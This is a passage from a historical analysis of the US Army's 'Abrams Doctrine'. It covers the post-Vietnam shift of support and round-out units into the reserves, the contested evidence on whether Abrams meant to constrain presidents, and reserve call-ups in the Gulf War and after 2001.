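The Army could also have chosen fewer divisions with more support. Two career officers, Zeb Bradford and Frederic Brown, had argued in a 1973 book that an Army of 762,000 should have 11 well-equipped divisions, or about 69,000 people per division. Such a force would probably have needed fewer reservists at the start of a war. Schlesinger feared that Congress would respond to fewer divisions by cutting the Army to perhaps 690,000 people without adding money for equipment. The dependence on reservists therefore came partly from a judgment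 about what Congress would pay for. Whether Abrams also meant to restrain presidents is disputed, but budgets, recruiting and the Soviet threat are enough to explain what he did.

His plan did protect the Army's size. The Army asked Congress not to cut its manpower for fiscal 1975, arguing that it could not create new combat units if it lost people, and for the first time in five years Congress made no cut.

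In August 1974 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Sam Nunn that required the Pentagon to remove 18,000 noncombat troops from Europe and allowed it to replace them with the same number of combat troops. Schlesinger strongly supported the amendment. According to Major Abrams, it headed off Senator Mike Mansfield's proposal to bring troops home from Europe, which would probably have forced the Army to disband the returning units. But the amendment also halved the time the Army had to create the new divisions, from four years to two.

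### Round-out brigades

Even with the conversions, the Army did not have enough active soldiers to fill the three new divisions. A division normally had three combat brigades. Each new division would have two active brigades and a third from the reserves, an arrangement called round-out. The reserve brigade trained with its division in peacetime and was supposed to deploy with it in a war.

The Army had already used round-out for battalions, and Abrams extended it to whole brigades. Lewis Sorley, his biographer, credits the proposal to DePuy, who had told Abrams that the Army had the resources for "ten good divisions, not thirteen". Other active divisions in the United States were to add reserve battalions when they deployed, and a few might add a fourth brigade from the reserves.

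Round-out let the Army count 16 active divisions while paying some of their soldiers part-time wages. It also helped the reserve units involved. According to NCFA, round-out brigades had the same priority for equipment as active units, while much of the reserve force had old or missing gear.

The plan gave the reserve brigades time to prepare, which mattered because relying on them looks riskier than relying on reserve truck companies. The new divisions were infantry, and the Army did not intend them to be the first reinforcements to Europe. It also could not move all its divisions overseas at once, so the round-out brigades could train while other units went first.

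A president could also avoid this form of dependence more easily. An active division missing a brigade can borrow one from another active division, as long as the Army is not using all its active divisions. In 1990 the Army sent divisions to the Persian Gulf without their round-out brigades. A missing fuel or hospital unit is harder to replace if the active component has few like it. The support units therefore matter more to the doctrine than the combat brigades, although the brigades were the more novel part of Abrams's plan.

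### The risks that planners saw

The Army knew that many reserve units were not ready. In 1970 GAO auditors examined ten reserve units meant to mobilize and deploy quickly and found that none could do so as planned. In fiscal 1974 only one separate reserve brigade reported that its companies met the training standard. The next year just over half of the major reserve combat units did, but in October 1975 GAO still concluded that most reserve units could not carry out their missions.

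Equipment holdings grew more slowly than the official percentages. In 1972 the Army's reserve components had $3.8 billion of the $7.8 billion in equipment they needed for mobilization, or 49 percent. By 1976 they had $4.1 billion of $6.4 billion, or 64 percent. Most of that increase came from a lower requirement. The equipment they had in 1976 would have met only 53 percent of the 1972 requirement, and even that figure overstates the improvement because inflation was high.

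The active Army was in poor condition too. Markel and colleagues report that its two corps in Germany had only 88 percent of their authorized strength and more than a third of the Army's units in Europe were below 75 percent. They suggest that senior officers, who had also seen hastily trained draftees fight in earlier wars, therefore thought the gap between active and reserve units could be closed. This helps explain why Abrams was willing to put a reserve brigade in an active division.

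Two captains at the staff college, Wesley Clark and James Golden, studied the expansion in early 1975. According to Major Abrams, they warned that the faster schedule would cause shortages of people and equipment, poor maintenance and perhaps low morale, and would make the whole force of 24 active and reserve divisions less ready. When a support position became a combat position, the soldier in it had to learn a new job or move. The new divisions also cost about $2.5 billion over five years for bases and equipment.

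Clark and Golden also worried that the new infantry divisions were too lightly armed. In the Middle East war of October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian forces had done great damage to Israeli tanks and aircraft with modern missiles, and light infantry might not last long against similar weapons. The captains thought the Army might be creating light divisions first to turn them into armored ones later. Major Abrams saw some advantage in light divisions because ships and aircraft could move them faster.

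He was less sure about the reserve brigades. He wrote that the main disadvantage of relying on them was that no one could calculate how well they would fight. He also recognized that active divisions might have to begin a war with less support than they were used to until reserve units arrived. If the Army had guessed wrong about how much support it needed, its soldiers would pay "in blood".

By 1975 Schlesinger himself had doubts, saying that after Vietnam the country had gone "too far in reducing our active-duty ground forces". This matters for the Abrams Doctrine because war plans can depend on reserve units that are not ready when a war starts. A president might then delay the war, as the doctrine's supporters would hope, but he might also send active troops without enough support or hire contractors to fill the gap.

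### Making the reserves easier to call

Because the Army depended on reservists, it needed a way to call them up quickly. In 1975 the Pentagon was asking Congress to let the president call up a limited number without a national mobilization. Major Abrams described the request as a hedge against the thin support for the new divisions. Congress agreed in 1976, only three years after it had tried to restrain presidents with the War Powers Resolution, and created the call-up power that is now section 12304.

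Markel and colleagues take the new law as evidence that Congress either did not see the reserves as a check on the president or did not want them to be one, since the law removed an obstacle to using them. The law did make small call-ups easier, but it was far too limited for the war the Army was planning for. The 26 reserve support increments, at 16,000 people each, totaled 416,000. The law at first let the president call up 50,000, enough to fill about three increments even if the other services needed no one. For a war in Europe, he would still have had to declare a national emergency or go to Congress.

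## Did Abrams intend to limit presidents?

General Abrams relied on reserve support units because money and soldiers were limited. Since the 1980s, soldiers and historians have argued over whether he also meant to stop future presidents from fighting a large war without calling up the reserves, as Johnson did in Vietnam.

The argument mixes up three claims. The strongest is that the new structure was meant mainly to limit presidents. A weaker one is that Abrams saw this effect and welcomed it, but would have built the same Army anyway. The third is that other people attributed this motive to him years later, to explain the defeat in Vietnam or to defend the reserves' budgets. The evidence for the strongest claim is poor. The other two are compatible, and both are probably partly true.

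### The witnesses for intent

The best evidence that Abrams meant to limit presidents is the memory of one man, General John Vessey. Vessey worked closely with Abrams in the early 1970s and was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the 1980s. According to Crane and Gentile, Vessey recalled in a 1988 interview with Lewis Sorley, Abrams's biographer, that he and Abrams had discussed a force structure designed to limit a president's power to make war. Vessey, who had retired by then, was certain that Abrams intended this effect, "with malice aforethought".

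Writers on the doctrine often describe Abrams's plan with the phrase "malice aforethought." *Creighton Abrams and Active-Reserve Integration in Wartime* (Sorley, 1991) put the phrase into print, and Sorley made the same case in his 1992 biography, *Thunderbolt*. *The Abrams Doctrine* (Jones, 2004), an Army War College paper, traces the phrase to the 1988 interview, so the words are Vessey's, not Abrams's.

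Vessey's account deserves weight because he took part in the conversation he described. But Abrams died in September 1974, so Vessey was recalling something at least 13 years old. By 1988, the theory about Abrams's motive was also already in print. Vessey may have made the easy and honest mistake of remembering a conversation about the new structure's effects as one about its purpose.

Colonel Harry Summers, who had worked for Abrams as a young major during the reorganization, had put the theory in print. In *On Strategy*, his 1981 study of the Vietnam War, he argued that it was a fallacy to "commit the Army without first committing the American people". The Army's war college and staff college adopted the book as a text. Yet according to Jones, Summers did not cite Abrams in it, although a chief of staff who had rebuilt the Army on this principle would have been his best example.

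In a 1986 article, Summers did make the connection, writing that Abrams had deliberately created a structure that "could not be committed to sustained combat without mobilizing the reserves". He said the aim was to correct a major fault of Vietnam, where the Army was committed without the explicit support of the people through their representatives in Congress. Crane and Gentile found no earlier public statement that the Army needed such a check on presidents.

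Summers may have been keeping a confidence until enough time had passed. Crane (2002), in *Avoiding Vietnam*, a study of the Army's response to its defeat, says that some of Abrams's subordinates understood how the new structure would limit presidents but were careful not to admit it publicly for a decade. Or Summers may have developed his explanation of Vietnam first and only later noticed that Abrams's Army fitted it. The order of publication slightly favors the second possibility, since a book on this exact problem was the natural place to mention Abrams.

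Two sayings attributed to Abrams are weaker evidence because, as they stand, both are hearsay. *Keep the Reserves in the Fight*, a 2003 opinion article by Pullen, an Army colonel, opens with "If we go to war again, we're taking the reserves with us." Pullen wrote 29 years after Abrams's death and said only that the statement was "attributed" to Abrams. The note attached to it defines "reserves" but gives no source. Brookings' *A Citizen Check on War* has another version, "they're not taking us to war again without calling up the reserves", which Abrams "is said to have claimed".

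The version in Pullen's article could be a plain statement of military need by a general who had commanded an inexperienced army in Vietnam. The Brookings version refers to a "they", presumably the country's civilian leaders, and sounds more like a warning to them. Even if a reliable witness confirmed the Brookings version, it would show only that Abrams wanted a call-up in the next war, as the Joint Chiefs had in 1965, and not that he organized the Army to force one.

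### The records of the 1970s

Crane and Gentile found no mention of the motive in congressional hearings, briefings and articles from the period, or in interviews with Abrams's subordinates, recorded after his death and kept at the Army Heritage and Education Center. They add that Schlesinger, the defense secretary, thought of Abrams as the ideal "good servant", who always deferred to civilian control. Schlesinger's opinion is weak evidence, because he would have thought the same if Abrams had misled him.

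In his 1975 staff college thesis, Abrams's son never suggests that his father wanted to restrain presidents or make them seek public support. Major Abrams was well placed to know. He had a letter from General Weyand, his father's successor, explaining the decision to build 16 divisions. He had also interviewed Schlesinger and could draw on his own talks with his father. He discusses Vietnam several times without mentioning that Johnson refused to call up the reserves. His reason for thinking support units might belong in the reserves is that the active Army should concentrate on combat.

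Some of what Abrams's son, also an officer, wrote is evidence against the view that Abrams intended to limit presidents. He complained that since Vietnam the country had lost some of its "freedom to act unilaterally", and he called the War Powers Resolution a sign of "an underlying lack of resolve". He probably would not have described an existing restraint on presidents that way if he had known that his father was building another.

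Major Abrams also came very close to the subject in a passage on the end of the draft. He quoted the German analyst Erwin Häckel, who thought that governments with conscript armies were much more vulnerable to political dissent than those with volunteer armies. He didn't ask the obvious next question, whether calling up reservists would bring some of that vulnerability back, and went on to discuss how many volunteers the Army could recruit.

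The son's recollections of private conversations don't support the theory either. In the spring of 1973 he asked his father what he would do if the volunteer Army failed. General Abrams answered with a story about two surrounded company commanders, one of whom told his men that being surrounded only brought the enemy within reach. Before he became chief of staff, Abrams had also said he hoped people would remember him, like Pope John XXIII, as a conservative who "made the most changes", but he could have meant almost any changes.

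The hearings and the thesis contain no mention of a motive to limit presidents, which is roughly what one would expect whether or not Abrams had it. An officer with that motive had good reason not to write it down or tell Congress. Major Abrams thought his father probably considered it "impolitic" to explain all his views to a congressional committee, although he was referring to views about the worsening world situation. The thesis was not a safe place to reveal the motive either, since the Office of the Secretary of Defense had to clear its references to the Schlesinger interview.

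The failure of Abrams's subordinates to mention this motive in their interviews is harder to explain away. They were speaking after he had died and could no longer be embarrassed. If limiting presidents had been the main purpose of a reorganization they had to carry out, at least one of them should have brought it up, though some may have been protecting his reputation or their own careers. But if Abrams only remarked to Vessey that the new structure would make a president think twice, the others might never have heard about it, or might not have thought it worth recording.

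The force structure is better evidence of the main purpose because it does not depend on anyone's candor. The shift of support units into the reserves began under Westmoreland, and the 16-division plan still left enough active support, on paper, for seven divisions, about as many as the Army had in Vietnam at the peak. Someone whose chief aim was to prevent another war like Vietnam from being fought without a reserve call-up would probably have left active support for fewer divisions.

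That leaves the weaker claim that Abrams noticed the effect on presidents and liked it. Vessey's recollection supports this, and the documents do not contradict it. Even Crane and Gentile allow that the Army might have seen the limit on presidents as "a positive collateral spinoff". Nearly everyone who had served in Vietnam knew that Johnson had kept the reserves at home, so at least some of the officers planning the new Army probably saw what their plan meant for the next president. Vessey's recollection alone cannot establish whether Abrams cared much about it.

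### How the theory became official

After 1986, Summers's account spread quickly and became the standard explanation of what Abrams had done. It suited an Army trying to understand its defeat. If Johnson had lost the war by failing to commit the public, much of the blame lay with civilians, and the Army had already fixed the problem.

By the late 1990s the theory appeared in the Pentagon's own studies. In April 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered a review of how to integrate the reserves more fully into the Army's missions, including possible changes in the balance between active and reserve units. According to Crane and Gentile, the resulting report acknowledged that the Army had too many critical support units in components that could not respond as fast as the active force, but recommended keeping the balance as it was. The report said the policy was meant to "limit the executive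 branch's ability to commit troops" to large operations abroad without political support. If the Army changed its structure to deploy faster, "this political 'check and balance' would no longer exist".

This was an odd position for the Defense Department to take. Its report accepted a slower Army to preserve a limit on the president, on the basis of a motive that nobody had documented. The report also turned Summers's claim about the past into a reason for future policy. By 2002, according to Crane, some people saw the check on presidents as a key objective of the Total Force policy.

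The National Guard's posture statement for fiscal 2000, which Jones quotes, gave a different version, saying that the policy was "designed to gain popular support for military operations from the American public". The Cohen report said call-ups were valuable because they might keep a president out of a war, while the Guard presented them as a way to win public support for one. Both effects are possible, but they require different evidence. A surge of patriotism after a call-up would support the Guard's version and cast some doubt on the Cohen report's.

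Jones offered a third interpretation, arguing that reservists help get the Army out of a failing war because their home communities press members of Congress to end it. He rejected the ideas that Abrams had set out to restrict presidents and that a call-up guarantees support. Jones suggested that Abrams may have wanted such a way out because of his experience in Vietnam, but he cited no document or witness. His account is more useful as a hypothesis about how wars end than as evidence about Abrams.

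### Who gained from it

The theory also helped the reserves defend their budgets. If reservists were a democratic safeguard, cutting their units or moving their work to the active Army would weaken that safeguard, even if it saved money or sped up deployments. The Foreign Policy Research Institute observes that reserve leaders "trumpeted" the doctrine because it justified their missions and size and secured them some resources.

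They needed such arguments after the Cold War, when the Soviet threat no longer explained why the Army had so many reserve units. In a 2001 paper for the Army's professional association, AUSA, *Crossroads in U.S. Military Capability*, John Groves placed the Abrams Doctrine at the center of the debate over which missions reservists should perform in peacetime. Two years later, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to rely less on early call-ups, Pullen defended the doctrine mainly with an argument that did not depend on Vessey's recollections. He wrote that Abrams's policy had worked "whatever his intent", because it gave the reserves relevance and so helped to rebuild them.

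Other defenders relied more on the theory about Abrams. *Forgetting the Lessons of Vietnam* (Cooper 2016), an Air War College paper by a lieutenant colonel in the Army National Guard, opposed an Army plan to shrink the Guard from about 350,000 people to 315,000 by fiscal 2018 and spend the savings on active troops. Cooper argued that keeping the same units in the reserve components costs 80 percent less, but his main objection was that the cuts would make it easier for a president to go to war without the support of Congress and the public. He stated as fact that Abrams had wanted to shift the balance between civilian leaders and the military "in favor of the military".

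A federal commission on the Army's future recommended against most of the proposed Guard cuts. The theory about Abrams may not have persuaded it, since governors and members of Congress had also objected to the plan, and the Guard brings jobs and disaster relief to every state.

The skeptics were taking part in the same disputes, and the argument over Abrams's intent has rarely been only about history. Crane questioned the motive in 2002 while arguing that the Army had to change its mix of active and reserve support units to handle peacekeeping and counterinsurgency. He and Gentile returned to the subject in December 2015 because they worried that a misunderstanding of Abrams would distort that same commission's advice. Their archival evidence does not depend on their policy views, just as Vessey's memory does not depend on the Guard's budget.

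### The objection about civilian control

If Abrams did set out to limit presidents, he probably had no right to. The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise armies. It gives the Army's chief of staff no part in deciding when the country should fight. Crane and Gentile suggest that the "check and balance" the Cohen report called for preserving is not in the Constitution.

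The historian Eliot Cohen accepted that the effort was deliberate and objected to it strongly. In a 2002 book that Jones quotes, he called it an attempt to "tie the hands of policymakers" through organizational changes that looked merely technical. He also thought soldiers asked too much when they demanded that the administration, Congress and the public all be united before a war. The country has rarely had such unity, he argued, so civilians would always fall short and "the soldiers will always have an excuse".

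Defenders of the structure can reply that elected leaders approved it. Schlesinger endorsed the larger number of divisions, and Abrams announced his goal in a House hearing. Congress had been pushing in the same direction for years. According to Major Abrams, at a briefing in February 1975 the Army showed legislators a chart of eight congressional reports and laws that had urged it to use its people more efficiently. That month Senator Strom Thurmond asked the Army whether it really needed 785,000 people or 16 divisions. Congress could have paid for more active support units then or in any budget since.

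This is a good answer to the charge that generals imposed the structure on the country. Every decision about which forces to buy limits what later presidents can do, and Congress is entitled to make such decisions, even to restrain them. But the legislators of the 1970s thought they were paying for more combat power with fewer support troops. If Vessey was right, Abrams kept one of his reasons from Congress, so its votes for the budget did not endorse that reason.

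The constitutional objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a general secretly designed the Army to control presidents, which is the version of the story with the least evidence. It is much weaker against a side effect that Congress could see and reverse. Jones doubted that there had been any secret plan, but he still thought the legend might do harm, because civilian leaders would naturally regard such a scheme as disingenuous. He urged the designers of any future policy to be open about their motives from the start.

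## The Gulf War call-up, 1990–1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the United States fought its first large war with the Army Abrams had helped design. President George H. W. Bush ordered the largest reserve call-up since the Korean War, and Congress authorized the war before the fighting began. Supporters of the Abrams Doctrine have good reason to call this their best case. Cooper, the Guard officer who opposed cuts to the Guard in 2016, uses it to argue that a president who needs reservists must first win over Congress and the public.

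### The call-ups and the deployments

US troops began moving to Saudi Arabia on 7 August to deter Iraq from invading it too. On 22 August Bush signed an order letting the Pentagon call up reserve units. Bush (1990) reported the order in a short letter to the leaders of both houses of Congress but did not ask for approval.

President George H. W. Bush was the first president to use the limited call-up power that Congress had created in 1976, now section 12304 of Title 10. Fitzwater (1990), the White House press secretary, said the administration did not expect to come close to the legal limit of 200,000 people. By December the Pentagon had authorized the services to call up 188,000. The ceilings in the table come from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report on the Army's support units.

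| Date | Event | Reservists the services could call up |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 1990 | First US troops leave for Saudi Arabia | None |
| 22–23 August | Bush orders a limited call-up | 48,800 |
| 8 November | Bush announces a larger force, able to attack | 48,800 |
| 14 November | Pentagon raises the ceiling | 125,000 |
| 29 November | UN Security Council authorizes force if Iraq stays in Kuwait past 15 January | 125,000 |
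| 1 December | Pentagon raises the ceiling again | 188,000 |
| 12 January 1991 | Congress votes to authorize the war | 188,000 |
| 17 January | Air war begins | 188,000 |
| 18–19 January | Bush orders a partial mobilization | 360,000 |
| 24 February | Ground attack begins and lasts about 100 hours | 360,000 |

The services called up fewer people than the final ceiling allowed. GAO gives a total of about 213,000, while Cooper gives 228,000, of whom 106,000 served in the combat zone. The Army called up more than 140,000 and sent about 74,000 of them to the Gulf. The others helped ship the force overseas or filled jobs that deployed soldiers had left in the United States and Europe.

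Besides capping the number of reservists a president could call up, the law at the time limited their duty to 90 days, with one extension of another 90. The president could call up whole units and a small number of people who held individual assignments, but not members of the Individual Ready Reserve. Many units had empty positions that the Army could not fill from that reserve, so it took people from units that were staying home. This would have made those units less useful if the war had gone on.

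The limits also affected which units went. The Army held back some scarce units, including those for water purification, in case the first group had to go home after 90 days. To stay under the Pentagon's ceilings, it formed 94 small units from parts of larger ones, such as an intelligence unit's linguists or part of a hospital. It left behind more than half of the 33 senior reserve headquarters it had earmarked for a war in the region. One of these, the 377th Theater Army Area Command, had helped write the war plans. Before the call-up, the Army had put together a substitute from active soldiers, and it kept the substitute because it was working well.

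An Army official calculated that the first phase required more than 80,000 support soldiers from the reserves, but the August ceiling allowed the Army 25,000. Other officials told GAO that a small start was reasonable, partly because "public support for the operation needed to be gauged". This is some evidence that the government linked calling up reservists to public opinion, as the doctrine assumes. But the caution applied to the number of reservists called up, and the deployment still went ahead.

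The 180-day limit could have forced Bush to attack early or lose some of his support units. He extended the first 90 days in November, but the reservists called up in August would have reached 180 days around 20 February, just before the ground attack. He avoided the problem by ordering a partial mobilization on 18 January, the day after the bombing began. The order let reservists serve for more than 180 days and let the total called up exceed 200,000 (Fitzwater, 1991).

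A partial mobilization requires a national emergency, but Bush had already declared one on the day of the invasion. The White House's *Executive Order 12743* (1991) relied on that declaration. Bush could therefore lift the strictest limit in the call-up law by signing an order, without Congress's approval.

Army planners had expected a partial mobilization within days of the first call-up, and in 1976 the secretary of defense had also told Congress to expect an early decision. Bush waited almost five months to order one. GAO's history of the law offers a possible reason. Congress created the limited call-up so that a president could respond to a crisis without declaring an emergency that might be provocative or have "undesirable international or domestic consequences". Congress's aim of causing less alarm conflicts with the doctrine, which relies on a call-up getting the public's attention.

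### Work that only reservists could do

The Gulf War is much better evidence than Vietnam that a large war can require reservists. By 1990 they made up more than two-thirds of the Army's support forces. The active Army had one water purification team, one graves registration unit, which recovers and identifies the dead, and no units for holding prisoners of war. Movement control teams, which coordinate transport, and port units were also mainly in the reserves.

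During the war the Army sent every graves registration and heavy truck unit it had, all available water supply companies, and nearly all its medium truck and postal units. It also sent almost all its prisoner-of-war units, but still had to convert 22 other military police companies into prison guards and hand its prisoners over to Saudi Arabia. Yet it sent only about a fifth of its combat forces. The Army's dependence on mobilization showed in this shortage of support units.

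In the mid-1970s the Army had, on paper, enough active-duty support units for about seven divisions. The first force sent to Saudi Arabia in 1990 was to have four and a third, but GAO thought it clear from the outset that the Army could not sustain even that buildup without reserve support units. One reason was the desert, where troops needed unusual amounts of water and supplies had to travel very long distances.

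A president could still begin a deployment without reservists. For the first weeks the Army relied on active units, volunteers, contractors and the Saudi government, which provided meals, water, transport and hospital beds. Ammunition piled up at a Saudi port because the Army had nobody to distribute it, and one official said an accident or attack there could have destroyed the whole port. Iraq did not attack, and the Army had about six months to fix such problems. With a poorer host country or an enemy that attacked sooner, the same shortages might have led to deaths.

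Bush therefore seems to have needed reservists for the war he fought, especially for the offensive, which used seven and two-thirds Army divisions. He needed them less when he first decided to commit American forces.

### The round-out brigades

The Army's plans also relied on reservists for combat. Two of the divisions it sent in August and September, the 24th Infantry and the 1st Cavalry, were each supposed to fight with a round-out brigade from the National Guard, but the Army sent them with active brigades instead. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced on 8 November that he would activate three round-out brigades: the 48th from Georgia, the 155th from Mississippi and the 256th from Louisiana. The brigades, with about 4,000 soldiers each, reported for duty between 30 November and 7 December, but none of them left the United States.

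The Pentagon gave several reasons, the first of which was the time limit. A brigade that had to train and then ship its tanks to Saudi Arabia would have used up much of its 180 days before it could fight. This argument was reasonable until 5 November, when Congress doubled both 90-day periods for combat units, according to the notes to *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. The Pentagon also said that it had had no definite need for Guard combat brigades until Bush decided to build an offensive force, and that it had always meant round-out brigades to leave 30 to 90 days into a crisis rather than in the first days.

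Once the brigades were on duty, the main obstacle was training. GAO's *National Guard* (1991) describes the problems. The brigades' commanders had estimated that they needed at most 40 days to get ready, but the active officers who took over their training planned for 91 to 135. Gun crews had practiced on ranges where they knew the location of every target. Many mechanics could not repair the turrets on their armored vehicles, and supply clerks in one brigade ordered parts for an older model of tank. About a third of the soldiers could not deploy until dentists had treated them or completed their records.

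Nearly 9,000 active soldiers worked to prepare roughly 12,000 Guard soldiers. One active division had to give up most of its own training to help. The Army certified only the 48th Brigade as ready for combat, after 90 days, at about the time the war ended.

Many in the Guard believed that active-duty generals had never wanted to send the brigades, because a good performance would have weakened the case for a large active Army after the Cold War. Stephen Duncan, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the reserves, defended the Guard without making that accusation. In a reply printed with GAO's report, he called its account of the difficulties "generally overstated". He pointed out that 297 other Army National Guard units, with 37,040 soldiers, had gone to the Gulf, including two field artillery brigades. Guard brigades and similar formations had left an average of 31 days after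 entering federal service.

The suspicion is hard to dismiss entirely, since the Army never wrote down the standard the brigades had to meet. But GAO's *Army Training* (1992) compared the Guard brigades with the active ones that replaced them and found the active brigades more proficient on almost every objective measure. GAO's 1992 testimony to Congress, *Operation Desert Storm*, suggested that people may have expected too much of part-time combat units. An armored brigade has to coordinate thousands of people under fire, and 39 training days a year are probably too few to learn how.

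The fate of these brigades supports the view that the doctrine depends on support units. Activating the brigades took thousands of people in three states away from their jobs and families, the kind of burden that is supposed to make communities pay attention. But the Army had other combat brigades and attacked without these.

### Did the call-up produce the debate?

On 8 January 1991 Bush asked Congress to support the use of force. Four days later both houses voted down resolutions that would have given economic sanctions more time, then authorized the war by 250 votes to 183 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate. Congress had debated the war seriously and voted narrowly for it before the bombing began. This is very close to what the doctrine's supporters want, but it supports their case only if the call-up contributed to it.

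The dates are weak evidence that the call-ups alerted the public, because each deployment decision came before the call-up that supported it. Troops had been leaving for Saudi Arabia for two weeks when Bush signed the August call-up order, and he announced the offensive force six days before the Pentagon raised its ceiling on reservists to 125,000. People who followed the news already knew that the country might be going to war.

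Congress was also fairly calm after the first call-up. In early October both houses passed resolutions supporting the deployment by very large majorities. Strong opposition appeared only after 8 November, when Bush changed the purpose of the force from defending Saudi Arabia to possibly attacking Iraq. The number of reservists almost quadrupled in the same weeks, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes. But the arguments that followed were mostly about whether sanctions would work, how many Americans would die and whether a president could start such a war on his own authority. More than fifty members of Congress sued Bush over that last question. Legislators certainly heard from the families of reservists, and some spoke about them, but Congress would very likely have paid attention to a war involving half a million Americans even if all of them had been full-time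 soldiers.

Earlier wars also suggest that a reserve call-up and a congressional vote can each happen without the other. President Truman called up large numbers of reservists for Korea and never asked Congress to authorize the war. President Johnson obtained the Tonkin Gulf Resolution without calling up any reservists.

A more modest and more plausible claim for the doctrine is that the need for reservists may have made Bush more open about the size of the war. Johnson had understated his plans in 1965. Bush would have found that difficult, because the law required him to report to Congress within 24 hours of authorizing a call-up, and the units he needed came from towns all over the country. But he was also moving an armored corps from Germany and asking the UN for a deadline, neither of which he could have done quietly.

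### What the polls showed

Under the National Guard's version of the doctrine, a call-up should increase public support for a war. But according to the historian Charles Gross, whom Jones quotes, support for Bush's Gulf policy fell sharply after August, the mobilization had "no impact" on the decline, and support recovered only when combat began.

Gross's point needs some qualification, because Bush's overall approval in Gallup's polls fell from about 75 percent in mid-August to the mid-50s in October, before most of the reservists had received their orders. Bush had also broken a promise not to raise taxes that autumn, so the Gulf was not the only cause of the drop. The polls are therefore little help in judging how the larger call-ups of November and December affected public opinion. The effect of the fighting is much clearer, since Bush's approval rose above 80 percent within days of the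 first air strikes.

Cooper interprets the polls differently. He reports that 89 percent of the public approved of Bush's handling of the war when it ended, and he gives much of the credit to Bush's efforts to explain it and to his use of reservists. A quick victory with few American deaths seems a simpler explanation. Cooper's comparison with Somalia also weakens his argument. In December 1992 Bush sent troops there without mobilizing reservists and without much effort to persuade the public, and 74 percent supported the mission. Support had fallen to 43 percent by the following September, which Cooper attributes to the lack of political commitment. He may be right that a call-up makes support last longer, but the Gulf War cannot show it, because the ground fighting lasted only about four days.

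### Could Congress have stopped the war?

Bush consistently said he did not need Congress's permission. The day after he asked for the vote, he told reporters he thought he already had the authority to carry out the UN resolutions. When he signed the authorization on 14 January, he said that asking for support had not changed the executive branch's view of his powers. In June 1992 he told Texas Republicans he had not needed permission from "some old goat" in Congress. He later wrote in his memoirs that he would have ordered the attack even if Congress had voted against it.

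Those last two statements were easy to make after a victory. If three senators had switched their votes in January 1991, the resolution would have failed, and attacking after a public defeat would have been a great political risk. Bush said he wanted the resolution because it would show Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, that he had to withdraw. He did not say that using reservists required a vote in Congress. Legally it did not, and most of the reservists were already on duty.

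The call-up may even have made it harder for Congress to choose delay. Opponents of the war wanted to keep the troops in Saudi Arabia, perhaps for a year, while sanctions took effect. But the Army had already sent nearly all its units of several essential kinds, so it had few replacements. It would have had to keep the same reservists there much longer or reduce the force, which would have weakened the threat to Iraq. There is little evidence that this problem decided Bush against waiting, and he had other reasons not to wait. Still, Johnson had worried in 1965 that a call-up would make a war harder to leave, and by January 1991 Bush had a large force of reservists in the Gulf and a deadline three days after the congressional vote.

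After the war, the Pentagon tried to make the next one easier to start. Officials considered asking Congress to let a limited call-up last 180 days, with a 180-day extension, and include the Individual Ready Reserve. The Army decided to keep some active support units it had planned to disband, and it considered replacing some reserve support units with active ones in a five-division force for sudden crises. GAO saw some justification for shifting support work to active units but warned against shifting too much. It also doubted that Congress would agree, since legislators had already refused many of the reserve cuts the administration wanted.

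## Reservists in Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001

Reserve call-ups were still rare when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but they became routine over the next ten years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon kept tens of thousands of reservists on duty continuously for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. These wars are the longest test of the Abrams Doctrine. Both used reservists heavily and lasted long enough for citizens and Congress to judge them more than once.

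### Routine call-ups in the 1990s

Reservists contributed about 1 million days of duty a year to military operations in the 1980s, according to *Guarded reservists*, a February 2003 report in the magazine Government Executive. By 2003 the figure was about 13 million, equivalent to some 35,600 people serving every day of the year. President Bill Clinton ordered separate call-ups for Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and the US-enforced no-fly zones over Iraq. Some reservists answered four or five call-ups in a decade.

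These missions were much smaller than the Gulf War, but they needed specialists whom the Army kept mostly in the reserves. Reservists made up 97 percent of its civil affairs forces, who work with local officials and civilians, and 66 percent of its military police battalions. Pentagon officials found that even peacekeeping or a limited air campaign required a presidential call-up, so the military now needed reservists for much smaller operations than it had in the 1970s.

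The call-ups also became more predictable. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2004) explains that the Army published its schedule for the Balkans years in advance, which gave Guard and Reserve units time to train, and deployed them for about six months. Families and employers could plan around such a tour, but this also made the call-up less likely to start an argument about the mission.

Kosovo shows how little a reserve call-up could matter even when Congress was paying attention. On 27 April 1999, a month into the air war against Yugoslavia, Clinton authorized a call-up of reservists, and the Pentagon said it might need about 33,000. The next day, a resolution supporting the air war failed in the House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 tie. The bombing continued until Yugoslavia gave in that June.

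### One emergency for many missions

Before 2001 the Pentagon treated partial mobilization, under section 12302, as a second step for a crisis that had outgrown the limited call-up. President George W. Bush skipped the limited call-up and went straight to partial mobilization, declaring a national emergency on 14 September 2001. The Pentagon used that emergency to call up reservists for fighter patrols over American cities, the war in Afghanistan and, eighteen months later, the invasion of Iraq.

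A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which does not require Congress's approval. Bush and each of his successors renewed this one by sending Congress a brief notice. The law requires both houses to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Congress has let this one continue.

To call up reservists for Iraq, the Pentagon therefore only had to raise the ceilings it had set for each service. Bush did not need to declare a new emergency or issue a new call-up order. The table lists the call-ups alongside the votes in Congress. The reservist figures come from GAO, and the date of the peak comes from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

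| Date | The wars and Congress | Reservists |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2001 | Congress authorizes force against those responsible for the attacks, by 98–0 in the Senate and 420–1 in the House | Bush declares an emergency; the Pentagon lets the services call up 33,500 |
| 7 October 2001 | Bombing of Afghanistan begins | Call-ups continue, with the Air Force using the most |
| 10–11 October 2002 | Congress authorizes war with Iraq, by 296–133 in the House and 77–23 in the Senate | At least 50,000 already on duty |
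| January 2003 | US forces gather near Iraq | Call-ups begin to rise sharply |
| 12 February 2003 | Preparations continue | The Army alone has more than 100,000 on duty |
| 20 March 2003 | Invasion of Iraq begins | Call-ups still rising |
| May 2003 | Bush declares major combat over | Number on duty peaks |

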